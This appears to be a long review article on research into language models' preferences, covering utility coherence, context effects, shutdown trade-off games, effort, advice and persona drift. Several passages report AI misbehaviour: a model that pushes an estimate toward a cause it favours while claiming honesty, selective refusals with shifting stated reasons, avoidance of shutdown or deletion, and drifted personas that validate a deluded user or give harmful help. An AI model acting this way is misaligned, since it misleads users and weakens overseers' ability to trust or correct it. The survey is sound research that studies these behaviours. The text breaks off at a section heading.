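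It is unclear why the middle-sized model did best. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, may make preferences more coherent, but they didn't test this. Post-training may also matter, since GLM-4.5 Base scored 10.1 per cent while GLM-4.5 Hybrid without reasoning scored 79.5 per cent. The base model's low score comes mainly from local dips, since 87.4 per cent of its curves still showed a reliable upward trend. These dips may have been easier to detect because the researchers read the model's answer probabilities directly.

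### The same choice inside a writing task

People rarely ask an assistant which of two states of the world it prefers, but its preferences may affect what it writes for them. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) therefore varies the deployment context, the larger task in which a choice is embedded.

The researchers put one line before the question, such as "You are writing a reddit post", and another after the options telling the model to work through the choice as part of that task. The other tasks were a news article, a school essay and a vlog script, and a neutral version had no writing task. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing an option. No prompt told it to play a character, which would have given it a reason to answer differently. The five models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

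One experiment followed up an audit that found that GPT-4o-mini favoured richer countries of the Global North. Models compared 15 countries on matters of taste, such as which has better "vibes" or a more interesting culture, and on two questions that are more factual (which is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy). For each model and question, the researchers compared the model's choices between every pair of contexts. The choices differed significantly in 37 per cent of the 300 comparisons.

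The neutral prompt also influenced the models' preferences. On matters of taste, every model leaned further towards the Global North under the neutral prompt than on average, and further towards the Global South when writing a vlog. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average gap in rank between northern and southern countries shrank from 2.68 places under the neutral prompt to 0.67 when writing a vlog. An audit that used only the neutral prompt would have found a much stronger northern bias than users would see when asking for vlog scripts.

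The researchers checked whether any change to the prompt would have this effect. On Llama 3.3 70B, rewording the lines about the task made a significant difference in 3 of 30 tests and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150, compared with 22 of 60 for changing the task. Paraphrasing moved a country by 0.36 places on average, while changing the task moved it by 1.03 on the matters of taste. These are good controls, but they cover only one model and only the comparisons of countries, not the utilities.

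### Utilities under five tasks

For the utility experiment, the researchers chose 50 outcomes from six areas: money, human lives in seven regions, animals, the powers of AI systems, the model's own survival, and world events such as nuclear war. They asked about all 1,225 pairs 20 times in each context and fitted a separate Thurstonian model for each context.

The overall ranking changed little between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between any two, where 1 would mean identical rankings. An average of 60.8 per cent of outcomes still changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts, though five contexts make ten pairs, so each outcome had ten chances to do so. In any one pair, 21.9 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly, and the average change was 2.5 places out of 50.

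A high correlation across such different outcomes can hide many changes among close ones, as with the format changes that Mazeika and colleagues tried. The order within a subject was less stable. For human lives, the average correlation between contexts was 0.88, but Qwen's two least similar contexts had a correlation of only 0.42. Self-preservation also looks unstable, but it has only four outcomes, so swapping two neighbours is enough to reduce the correlation from 1 to 0.8, which is Claude's lowest figure.

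Reddit posts changed the rankings most. In these, Claude ranked owing money higher than it did elsewhere and became relatively favourable to a crash in the US housing market. In a school essay, for six of the seven regions, Claude ranked preventing an AI system from replicating and modifying itself above averting one death in that region. It did so for two regions in a vlog and for none in the other three contexts.

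The researchers call Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most context-sensitive of the five models. It had the most significant differences between contexts in both experiments, 33 of 60 for countries and 33.0 per cent for utilities, while Llama 3.1 8B had the fewest. But this count partly depends on how consistent a model's answers are within each context. When they barely vary, even a small change between contexts can be significant, so an erratic model can seem less sensitive than it is. On average, Llama 8B's outcomes moved about as far as Claude's, 2.7 places compared with 2.6.

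### A change of values or a guess about the task?

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* suggests that different contexts may activate different ways of judging that models learned from different kinds of text. But a model may keep one set of preferences and work out what each task calls for. For example, a million-dollar debt makes a better Reddit story than a modest windfall, and someone who asks for a travel vlog may want an enthusiastic case for Peru, even from a writer who would rather live in Switzerland. The researchers acknowledge that they did not distinguish between these explanations, but say their findings about context hold under either.

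That is right for a user who only wants to know what a model will write. It matters more when the question is whether the model has a stable outlook, because a person can write to order without changing their views. One test would be to ask the model, after it finishes the vlog, which outcome it would choose itself. Another would be to ask what a typical Reddit user would choose and check whether the model's own answers in a Reddit post match that prediction.

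The factual questions suggest that some of the shifts have nothing to do with values. Choices on the two factual questions differed significantly in 31 per cent of comparisons between contexts, not far below the 40 per cent for matters of taste. Claude was more sensitive to context on the factual questions, with 14 significant differences out of 20, against 19 out of 40 on the rest. "More democratic" leaves room for judgment, but life expectancy has a right answer in every context, so a model that gives different answers about it is probably recalling or weighing facts differently.

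Some shifts in preference are still hard to justify. A model's judgment about which region's preventable death it would be better to avert shouldn't depend on whether the answer will appear in an essay or a video, because the format doesn't affect the value of the life.

The effect doesn't require reasoning. When Llama 3.3 70B chose countries without reasoning first, 41 of 60 comparisons between contexts were significant, compared with 22 when it did reason. Qwen's utilities shifted significantly in 18.8 per cent of cases without reasoning and 29.4 per cent with it. Reasoning may therefore help a model keep a ladder in order while also letting the surrounding task influence its choice more.

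### Why the ratios move so much

The researchers measured how much the ratio between two outcomes' utilities changed across the five contexts. They gave "no change" a utility of 0 in every context, calculated the ratio for each pair of outcomes, ignoring any minus sign, and compared the largest of the five ratios with the smallest. For the typical pair, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest (the average of the five models' medians). Claude's median was the highest at 3.68, and Llama 3.1 8B's was the lowest at 1.69.

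Comparing the two most extreme of five contexts naturally gives a large number. Between two contexts, the typical change was 1.55-fold. Ratios also become unstable when the utility in the denominator is near zero:

| Context | Utility of A | Utility of B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 2.0 | 0.1 | 20 |
| School essay | 2.0 | 0.2 | 10 |

Here the ratio halves although B has moved by only 0.1, which might not change any rankings. This probably explains the most extreme results, such as a shift of more than 155-fold in 5 per cent of Mistral's pairs. Because the ratio is calculated without minus signs, it would also stay at 20 if B fell from 0.1 to −0.1, even though B would have gone from slightly better than no change to slightly worse.

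The ratio between two outcomes also depends on the choice of zero. Suppose they lie 3 and 1 units above "no change", and a new context makes "no change" one unit less attractive. They now lie 4 and 2 units above it, so their ratio falls from 3 to 2 even though the gap between them is the same. Something like this may have happened to Mistral, which rated the status quo much lower in Reddit posts.

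Dividing by the utility of receiving $1 million or $100 million avoids most of the trouble with small denominators. The ratio for human life still varied 1.84-fold and 1.93-fold across contexts, which is better evidence of real instability. But utility need not rise in proportion to money, so this doesn't support the researchers' claim that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double. The size of the shift also depends on the method. Qwen's median fell from 2.33 to 1.36 when the model answered without reasoning.

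### Points against shutdown

In both of these experiments, models compare outcomes that mostly happen to other people. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) instead offered models something in return for accepting a consequence to themselves. They wanted to know whether AI systems could have welfare, and thought a system that cares about its own fate should weigh it against other goals in an orderly way.

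Eight models each played a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The prompt gave them the goal of maximising their points. Picking 3 also brought an unwelcome consequence, with its intensity given in the prompt as a number from 0 to 10. The five consequences were a period of shutdown, a chance that the model's weights (its trained parameters) would be deleted, human oversight, a loss of capabilities and a loss of computing power. In a sixth version, picking 2 brought free time. Each model faced each intensity 50 times. A model that weighs the consequence against the points should pick 3 when the intensity is low and switch to 2 at some point as it rises.

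The researchers sorted the 48 combinations of model and consequence by how large, smooth and statistically reliable the change was. They counted one as adaptive, meaning that the model switched gradually, and four as threshold-based, meaning that it switched abruptly. They treated these five as coherent:

| Model | Consequence | Type | Intensity at which the model switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Loss of capabilities | Gradual | 5.15 |
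| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Deletion | Abrupt | 1.05 |
| GPT-4o | Loss of computing power | Abrupt | 2.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Deletion | Abrupt | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Deletion | Abrupt | 4.50 |

Seventeen more combinations showed a weak trade-off and 26 showed none. The paper reports some of its results inconsistently. The introduction puts the share of coherent combinations at 8.3 per cent and mentions seven models, and one passage describes only two threshold cases. The full results list eight models and five coherent combinations, or 10.4 per cent.

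Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the extra point as soon as there was any chance of deletion, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it until the chance reached 50 per cent. Opus 4.1 showed no trade-off for any other consequence.

Some reactions labelled "weak" are large. As the loss of capabilities became more severe, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always taking three points to never taking them, but this counts as weak because the change was irregular. As with the ladders, a model with orderly preferences can fail by chance. If its true rates at two neighbouring intensities were 55 and 50 per cent, 50 runs at each would put them in the wrong order about 27 per cent of the time.

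### Following instructions is not the same as having no preference

Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that current systems lack unified preference structures. The 26 combinations without a trade-off give little support to this conclusion, because the prompt told the models to maximise their points. Gemini Pro 1.5, for example, showed no trade-off for any consequence. A model that takes three points at every intensity is following its instructions, and its choices fit a simple utility function in which points outweigh everything else. It may dislike the idea of deletion but care more about instructions, or it may not believe that a game could delete it. The researchers acknowledge that they could not carry out the consequences.

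Avoiding the consequence also always meant losing one point, so the experiment could not show how many points a model would give up. Offering 3, 30 or 300 points for the same risk would be more informative. A model that refused 30 points at some level of risk should also refuse 3, and this would test coherence even if the model usually followed the instruction.

Some of the reactions that did occur may have been to the wording rather than the stakes. At an intensity of 0 there would be no shutdown, so taking three points had no downside, yet the curve fitted to GPT-4o's answers gives it only about a 10 per cent chance of taking them. The mere mention of shutdown seems to have deterred it. The one gradual reaction was Gemini 2.5 Pro's to the prompt about losing capabilities. That prompt defined its scale by the length of a shutdown, apparently by mistake, so it is unclear whether the model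 was weighing the lost capabilities or the shutdown.

A model might also avoid shutdown only because it could not earn more points afterwards. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this by telling the models that it was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices barely changed. GPT-4o became more averse to oversight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the three points less often, although a model that had been avoiding shutdown to earn points later would be expected to take them more often. GPT-5's response to a loss of capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers read as partial support for this explanation. But its slope only went from −0.20 to −0.16, and the final-round test used a fifth as many runs, so the loss of significance may just reflect the smaller sample.

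### Coarse order and fine order

The experiments suggest that models' broad rankings hold but their finer ones often change. In the points game, all 23 statistically significant trends ran in the sensible direction, with models less willing to take three points as the alternative became more attractive or the consequence more severe, though the changes from one step to the next were irregular. Models recognised the better of two steps on a ladder almost every time, but often didn't preserve that order when comparing each step with an unrelated alternative. They ranked disasters below cures in every writing task, but their ranking of lives in different regions changed between tasks.

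Any noisy chooser would show part of this effect, but it still limits what we can infer from a ranking. A model that prefers a cure for Alzheimer's disease to a nuclear war under a bare question will almost certainly do so in a news article. A slight preference for averting a death in one region over averting one in another may not carry over, so anyone who needs to rely on that preference in news articles would have to measure it there.

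## Whether stated preferences guide what models do

Even a preference that holds in every writing task might affect only the model's answers when someone asks what it prefers. A sports commentator can rank fifty teams consistently without caring which one wins. Similarly, a language model could learn from human writing which outcomes people describe as better, and repeat that ranking when asked, without the ranking influencing how it translates a letter or repairs a program.

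A model's stated preferences may not guide what it does, even if a utility function fits thousands of its forced choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that fitted utilities match models' open-ended answers, but those answers are also stated preferences, so the match doesn't show that the preferences guide behavior.

A model's preferences could affect what it picks when it can act on its choice, what it recommends to users, and how hard it works when success would bring about an outcome it prefers. In people, these effects usually occur together. Someone who loves elephants may visit a sanctuary, urge friends to donate to it and work late on its fundraising appeal. This seems to be less true of language models. There is strong evidence that their preferences shape their advice, but the evidence that they shape the models' own choices is mixed and varies from model to model, and there is little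 evidence that they make models work harder.

### Writing for a favoured cause

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether models' preferences affect their effort. They first fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were political policies and rescues of people or animals, grouped by country, religion and species. The preferences were very orderly by the usual standards. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices, and within each group they rose almost perfectly with the number of lives saved.

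The models then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and named something that a sponsor would fund if the entry won, such as saving 60 giant pandas. The researchers compared pairs of prompts that differed only in this outcome, with one outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other models, which were not told the outcomes, saw each pair of texts in both orders and judged which was better.

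More than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in a tie. In the rest, the text written for the preferred outcome won only 51.2 per cent of the time. The researchers ran other comparisons to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice:

| First prompt | Second prompt | First prompt's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
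| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| High-ranked outcome | Care at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

The plea improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the preferred outcome did so in none. The plea also changed the texts in ways that don't depend on the judges' taste. It made the failure reports 66 words longer on average, whereas the preferred outcome added fewer than two.

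Preferences may still have a small effect. For grant abstracts, the one written for the preferred outcome won 53.8 per cent of the time, with an interval of 49.5 to 58.3 per cent that barely includes 50 per cent. But any effect is far smaller than the effect of asking the model to try harder. A wider gap in utility did not reliably raise the win rate. The prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better writing than a competition with nothing at stake, and letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

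Models did, however, write worse texts for harmful outcomes, such as research into bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, even after the researchers had removed outright refusals. Zhou and Ackerman treat this result separately from the utility test because they chose outcomes that developers had probably trained every model to avoid. Yet a model would presumably also rank bioweapons far below pandas if asked. Models may put less effort into outcomes they dislike without putting more into those they like. This would also fit the result for pairs with the widest utility gaps, where the preferred outcome won 57.3 per cent of the time. Ackerman attributes that result to poor writing for the policies that models liked least. Alternatively, some of these texts may have been partial refusals that the filters missed.

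### Objections to the null result

The models may not have believed that a sponsor would save a thousand lives because of an essay. Ackerman has replied that harmful outcomes, presented in the same kind of prompt, did change the writing. When models reasoned first, they also rarely expressed suspicion and more often took the competition at face value. The reasoning is the more persuasive evidence, because a mention of bioweapons could put a model off even if it thought the competition was invented. The effect of the harmful outcomes therefore shows only that models took in the sentence about funding.

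Developers might also have trained models to do their best whatever the stakes. This seems to be true on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, where Ackerman reports that even a strong plea for effort did not raise scores. The researchers chose the four writing tasks because a plea did help there, so the models had room to improve. But training could still have taught models to work to the same standard regardless of who benefits. In that case, preferences might motivate a model if post-training did not prevent it. Testing models without post-training would help to settle this, but the study included none.

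The researchers also did not compare the models with people. A professional translator would probably translate a passage equally well for either of two charities, and we wouldn't conclude that the translator had no preference between them. Ackerman agrees that human data would be useful but thinks the main point holds without it. It does hold for these utilities and these tasks. But Zhou and Ackerman also suggest that the rankings are not desires like those that motivate people and animals, which is harder to support without knowing how people would behave in the same competition. The study also left out the most capable models because of their cost.

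### Advice, refusals and test scores

Preferences show up much more clearly in advice. For *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked five leading models which of two possible donation recipients they preferred, for every pair in a list of 72. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of the two to donate to. The models' preferences and advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the models again allocated more to the ones they preferred.

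The close match is not very surprising, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the model to give its own opinion. The refusals are better evidence that preferences guide behavior, since nothing in the prompt suggested that refusing should depend on a preference. All five models were more likely to refuse to give advice when they preferred the recipients less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

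Three of the models also gave different reasons for refusing, depending on their preferences. They called the donation a personal decision in 96 to 99 per cent of refusals for the quarter of the list they liked most, but in only 51 to 61 per cent for the quarter they liked least. For that bottom quarter, they claimed more often that they had to stay neutral. A user who saw only one refusal could not notice this pattern.

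The models' preferences had a tiny effect on their performance. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a named recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one tended to do worse, and two showed no clear relationship. In the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred. Longer tasks, such as web research and computer security puzzles, showed no significant difference, but that test covered only ten recipients and could have missed a small effect.

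Slama and colleagues offer two explanations. Training models to be helpful may suppress preferences that would otherwise affect their work, or the preferences may be shallow associations that affect how models rank options but little else. If the first explanation is right, preferences should have more influence when it is less clear what a helpful answer would be.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found that models' preferences influenced their answers to questions that users cannot easily check. In one experiment, a user asked how many spots there are on all living giraffes, and promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number and to a bad cause if it was not. Another version reversed the rule. Most models gave different estimates in the two versions. In one run where a low estimate would help the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered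 its estimate from 54 million spots to 36 million, below the threshold of 40 million. A summary of its reasoning shows that it insisted it was being honest as it did so.

In another of their experiments, models said which leisure activities they preferred, and in a separate conversation a user asked them to choose randomly between two activities. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models still tended to pick the one they had said they preferred. Compared with the donation advice, this is better evidence that preferences can influence an answer when the user hasn't asked for them, because preferences should not affect a random choice.

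In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues also found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that preferences never affect effort. The result may differ from that of the writing competition because completing the transfer directly brings about the favoured outcome, while writing a better essay only improves the chances of winning. No experiment has compared the two kinds of incentive in the same models.

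### Choosing what to do

A preference can also be about which tasks the model itself does. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate their motivation to do each of about 1,300 tasks from 0 to 100. Explaining code scored high and counting to a billion scored low. In separate sessions, the researchers gave the models two tasks and told them to choose one and do it. The models tended to choose the task they had rated higher. When a model chose the same task both times it saw a pair, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average. When it switched, the two ratings did not differ significantly.

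The researchers stopped the output as soon as the model chose a task, so this experiment shows which task a model picks but not how it carries it out. The choice was still more than hypothetical, because the model had no indication that it would be stopped before doing the work.

When the models did the tasks in other sessions, they tended to do better on those they had rated higher, with a correlation of 0.33 between motivation and overall quality. But the tasks differ in difficulty. A model could give counting to a billion a low rating because it cannot finish, and then get a low score for not finishing. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the consequence of success.

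Nahum and colleagues also tried to change the models' motivation. Promising $1,000 for success raised the ratings, but encouraging prompts did not consistently improve the work. Describing a task as meaningless or futile made the work worse. As with the harmful outcomes, quality was easier to lower than to raise. But one of the discouraging prompts said there was "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to make less effort.

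Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let three Claude models act on their preferences for ten or twenty minutes at a time. They first asked each model what it wanted to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often named consciousness, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 more often named AI and creativity. The models then moved around a virtual building with four rooms, each containing twenty letters to read and answer. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

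In some sessions the models explored freely. In others, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and the criticism room 2, or the model earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for entering the criticism room. The table gives the average number of letters that each model read in these two rooms over ten sessions:

| Model | Room | Free choice | Favourite room costs more | Criticism room pays more |
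|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Favourite topics | 4.6 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| | Criticism | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | Favourite topics | 9.8 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| | Criticism | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | Favourite topics | about 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| | Criticism | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.8 |

Opus 4 read the most letters on its favourite topics in all three conditions. Sonnet 4 had a stronger preference when exploring freely, but rewards reversed it. Sonnet 3.7 spread its reading almost evenly until rewards were introduced, so its stated interests were of little use in predicting what it would read.

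A model can follow a reward without being inconsistent, just as a person who prefers novels may read contracts for money. Reward-following is hard to interpret here because nobody told the models what the coins were for. Sonnet 4 often got stuck in loops and did not understand that it could keep reading after paying to enter a room. Its near-equal numbers in the cost condition may therefore reflect confusion more than a weak preference. The result is clearer for Opus 4, whose stated interests predicted what it read even when reading something else was cheaper or paid better.

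### Allowing "it depends"

Some researchers compare a model's ranking of values in the abstract with the ranking implied by its decisions in particular cases. A low correlation between the two suggests that the model does not follow its stated values. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found that the correlation depends heavily on whether the model is allowed not to choose.

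Researchers tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. For the stated ranking, models compared the values in pairs. For the revealed ranking, they decided what to do in 3,000 dilemmas in which values conflicted. When the models had to take a side in both tasks, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely between models. It generally rose when models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the paired comparisons and the researchers left those answers out. For Llama 3.1 405B, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the models could give neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

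Suppose a model firmly ranks truthfulness above creativity but has no settled preference between privacy and justice. If it has to rank those two, its answer may depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the options. That answer then becomes part of the stated ranking, although it doesn't predict how the model handles real conflicts between privacy and justice. Leaving such answers out removes noise and raises the correlation between the stated ranking and the model's behavior.

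In the dilemmas, however, some models gave neutral answers almost every time, so the researchers had to rank 16 values from the few decisions that remained. A correlation near zero may only mean that there were too few decisions to compare, and it does not show that the models act against their values. "It depends" may also be the right answer to a hard dilemma.

The figure of 0.7 excludes every comparison on which the model gave a neutral answer. Depending on the model, between 48 and 100 per cent of answers to the abstract questions were neutral. So a model's firm preferences may match its decisions well but cover only some of the comparisons.

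Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. If models can use such a ranking to decide cases, their decisions should then have matched it more closely. This happened for only a few models, and the Claude models' decisions matched it less closely. A list of 16 values in order of importance may be too crude to decide cases. For example, someone who ranks truthfulness above privacy need not tell a curious neighbour about a friend's illness.

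### Predicting a choice from reasons and from other choices

A model may also choose in an orderly way without being able to say what its choice depends on. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options, such as two drugs that scored low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep to the treatment. The model also named the attribute that mattered most. From 400 such problems on each subject, the researchers estimated how much weight the model gave to each attribute, using the formula

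log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄.

Here each d is the number of levels by which option A beats option B on an attribute, each β is the weight of that attribute, and β₀ allows for a bias towards A. Suppose β₀ is zero, efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety has a weight of 1. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is two levels better on safety, and they are otherwise equal. The log-odds of choosing A are 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the model should choose A about 38 per cent of the time. Safety is the main reason to expect B, even though efficacy has the larger weight.

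The formula predicted 80.4 per cent of choices on new problems, but the attribute the model named matched the one the formula identified only 61.0 per cent of the time. Some mismatches are harmless, because two attributes may matter almost equally. When one attribute clearly dominated, the mismatch rate fell to 11 per cent.

The researchers also examined 314 cases in which the formula identified a different attribute from the one the model named. Removing the formula's attribute changed the choice 59.2 per cent of the time, while removing the model's changed it 36.0 per cent of the time. The stated reason was often relevant, but the model's earlier choices better predicted what would change its choice.

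Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, found something similar in games. Three open-weight models answered questions from 15 tests of concern for others, for equality and for the environment. They also played three games in which these concerns could conflict with their own earnings. One was a public goods game, in which each player receives ten tokens a round and decides how many to contribute. Suppose that a contributed token returns 0.5 tokens to the player and 0.8 to the partner. The player loses 0.5 and the partner gains 0.8. A player who gives the partner's earnings a weight of a, and their own a weight of 1 − a, should contribute if

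0.8a > 0.5(1 − a),

which is true when a is above about 0.38.

A model that contributes nothing may be selfish, but it may also have failed to think ahead, repeated its last move out of habit, or made a random error. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated these other tendencies together with the preferences. The preferences estimated from the 15 tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but a description fitted to play in one game had some predictive value in the others.

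This suggests that the models' play has some consistency that the tests do not detect. That consistency may not come from values, because the games share a format and some of what carries over may be a way of playing. Most of the data also come from models that the researchers had told to hold particular priorities, such as caring only about the environment, so the data partly measure how consistently a model plays an assigned character. Still, a model's record in one game predicted its play in another more reliably than its answers to tests of the same preferences did.

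## Persona drift in long conversations

Most of the experiments so far questioned a model at the start of a new conversation. People often have much longer conversations with assistants, and a reply on the hundredth turn depends on everything before it. Persona drift is a model's gradual movement away from its default or assigned persona during a conversation.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the same network can have very different utilities when it plays different characters, so drift could change a model's preferences. But a persona can also become chattier or more poetic without changing its preferences. Most studies of drift have measured tone, obedience to instructions or activity inside the network, and only a few have compared a model's preferences before and after drift.

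### Forgetting the opening instructions

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA-2-70B talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy began with its own instruction, such as to reply only in French or to be joyful. To test a copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a predetermined question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program then scored the answer, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French.

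Over 200 conversations, the copies became markedly worse at following their instructions within eight rounds. They also gradually began to follow their partner's instruction, which they could only pick up from the partner's messages.

Li and colleagues suspected that the drift came from attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight each earlier token has when a model produces the next one. In the smaller LLaMA-2-7B, the share of attention on the opening instruction stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. This shows only that fading attention and drift occur together, but artificially increasing attention to the instruction did reduce drift, which makes the explanation more plausible.

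The experiment measured how well models keep following an instruction, such as to answer in French, rather than what they prefer. Assigned values can fade in a similar way. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports that when Gemma 3 27B was told at the first turn to be strongly for or against benevolence, its answers moved back towards neutral over 100 turns. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work in which models stopped following a user's constraints and returned to their usual manner. These results may suggest that models return to a default, but they don't show whether that default is stable.

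### How to find the Assistant inside a network

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied drift away from the default persona in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They first had each model play 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. For each character, the model answered the same 240 questions under five different prompts, giving 1,200 replies. The researchers discarded replies in which the model had not taken on the role, then averaged the model's activations over the rest. This average, called a role vector, is a list of numbers that describes the network's typical state while it plays that character.

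They then found the dimension along which the role vectors differed most. In all three models, evaluators, reviewers and consultants were near one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were near the other. The default Assistant was near the consultants' end. To get a direction they could use in any model, the researchers subtracted the average vector of the fully played characters from the default Assistant's average vector, and they called the result the Assistant Axis.

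Projecting a reply onto the axis means measuring how far its activations lie in that direction. Suppose a network had only two activations and the axis was (0.8, 0.6). A reply with activations of 5 and 10 would have a projection of 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 10, and one with activations of 5 and 0 would have a projection of 4. The second reply's lower projection means that it is less like the Assistant's usual replies.

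To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues shifted the models' activations along it. Shifting them away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt other personas. When Qwen was asked to act as an economist, its answers normally named Alibaba as its developer, but after a shift they gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Larger shifts often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

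### Which conversations cause drift

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas for every pairing of model and simulated user, then averaged the projections at each turn. The tested models stayed within their usual range when helping with code or writing. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved steadily away from the Assistant, whichever model played the user.

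Users' messages partly explain the drift. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept models near the Assistant persona. Models moved away from it when users disclosed emotional distress, pressed them to reflect on their own nature, or demanded to know what their experience was like. This is probably because a consultant has a standard way to answer a request for a checklist, while a frightened person seems to want a friend, and a question about what it is like to run out of tokens invites a more poetic answer.

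The content of a user's message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message. On this view, a model drifts because the conversation becomes less and less like ordinary assistance, not because its character gradually weakens. But a single message also shows what kind of conversation it belongs to, so the effect of the latest message can't be fully separated from that of earlier ones using these figures.

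Drift made harmful replies more likely. The researchers prompted models to play different characters for one turn and then asked a harmful question, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The choice of character also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. In one longer conversation, Qwen assured a user with growing delusions about AI consciousness that they were not losing touch with reality, even after the user said their family was worried.

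### Limiting movement along the axis

Lu and colleagues reduced such behaviour with activation capping, which stops the projection from falling below a chosen threshold. If h is the set of activations in a layer, v is the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ is the threshold, the method replaces h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection. Suppose the threshold is 10. If the projection is 7, the formula adds 3 units in the direction of the Assistant and brings it up to 10. If the projection is 12, nothing changes. The researchers applied this in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

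Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent on prompts designed to make a model adopt a harmful persona. It did not reduce overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is impressive because the threshold was close to the average projection of ordinary Assistant replies, so capping probably altered many replies that had nothing wrong with them.

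Capping may still reduce performance more than the researchers measured, because they tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and picked one that did well on these same tests. They did not test fiction, which often requires leaving the Assistant's voice. The 60 per cent figure comes from single harmful prompts. For long conversations, the evidence is a handful of case studies in which the researchers replayed the user's messages to a capped model. Qwen then responded more cautiously to the deluded user, and Llama recognised signs of distress in a suicidal user whom it had encouraged without the cap.

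These experiments measured persona and harmful behaviour, so they do not show whether a model that has moved along the axis would rank outcomes differently. None of the three models was a frontier model or used extended reasoning.

### Drift in coding sessions

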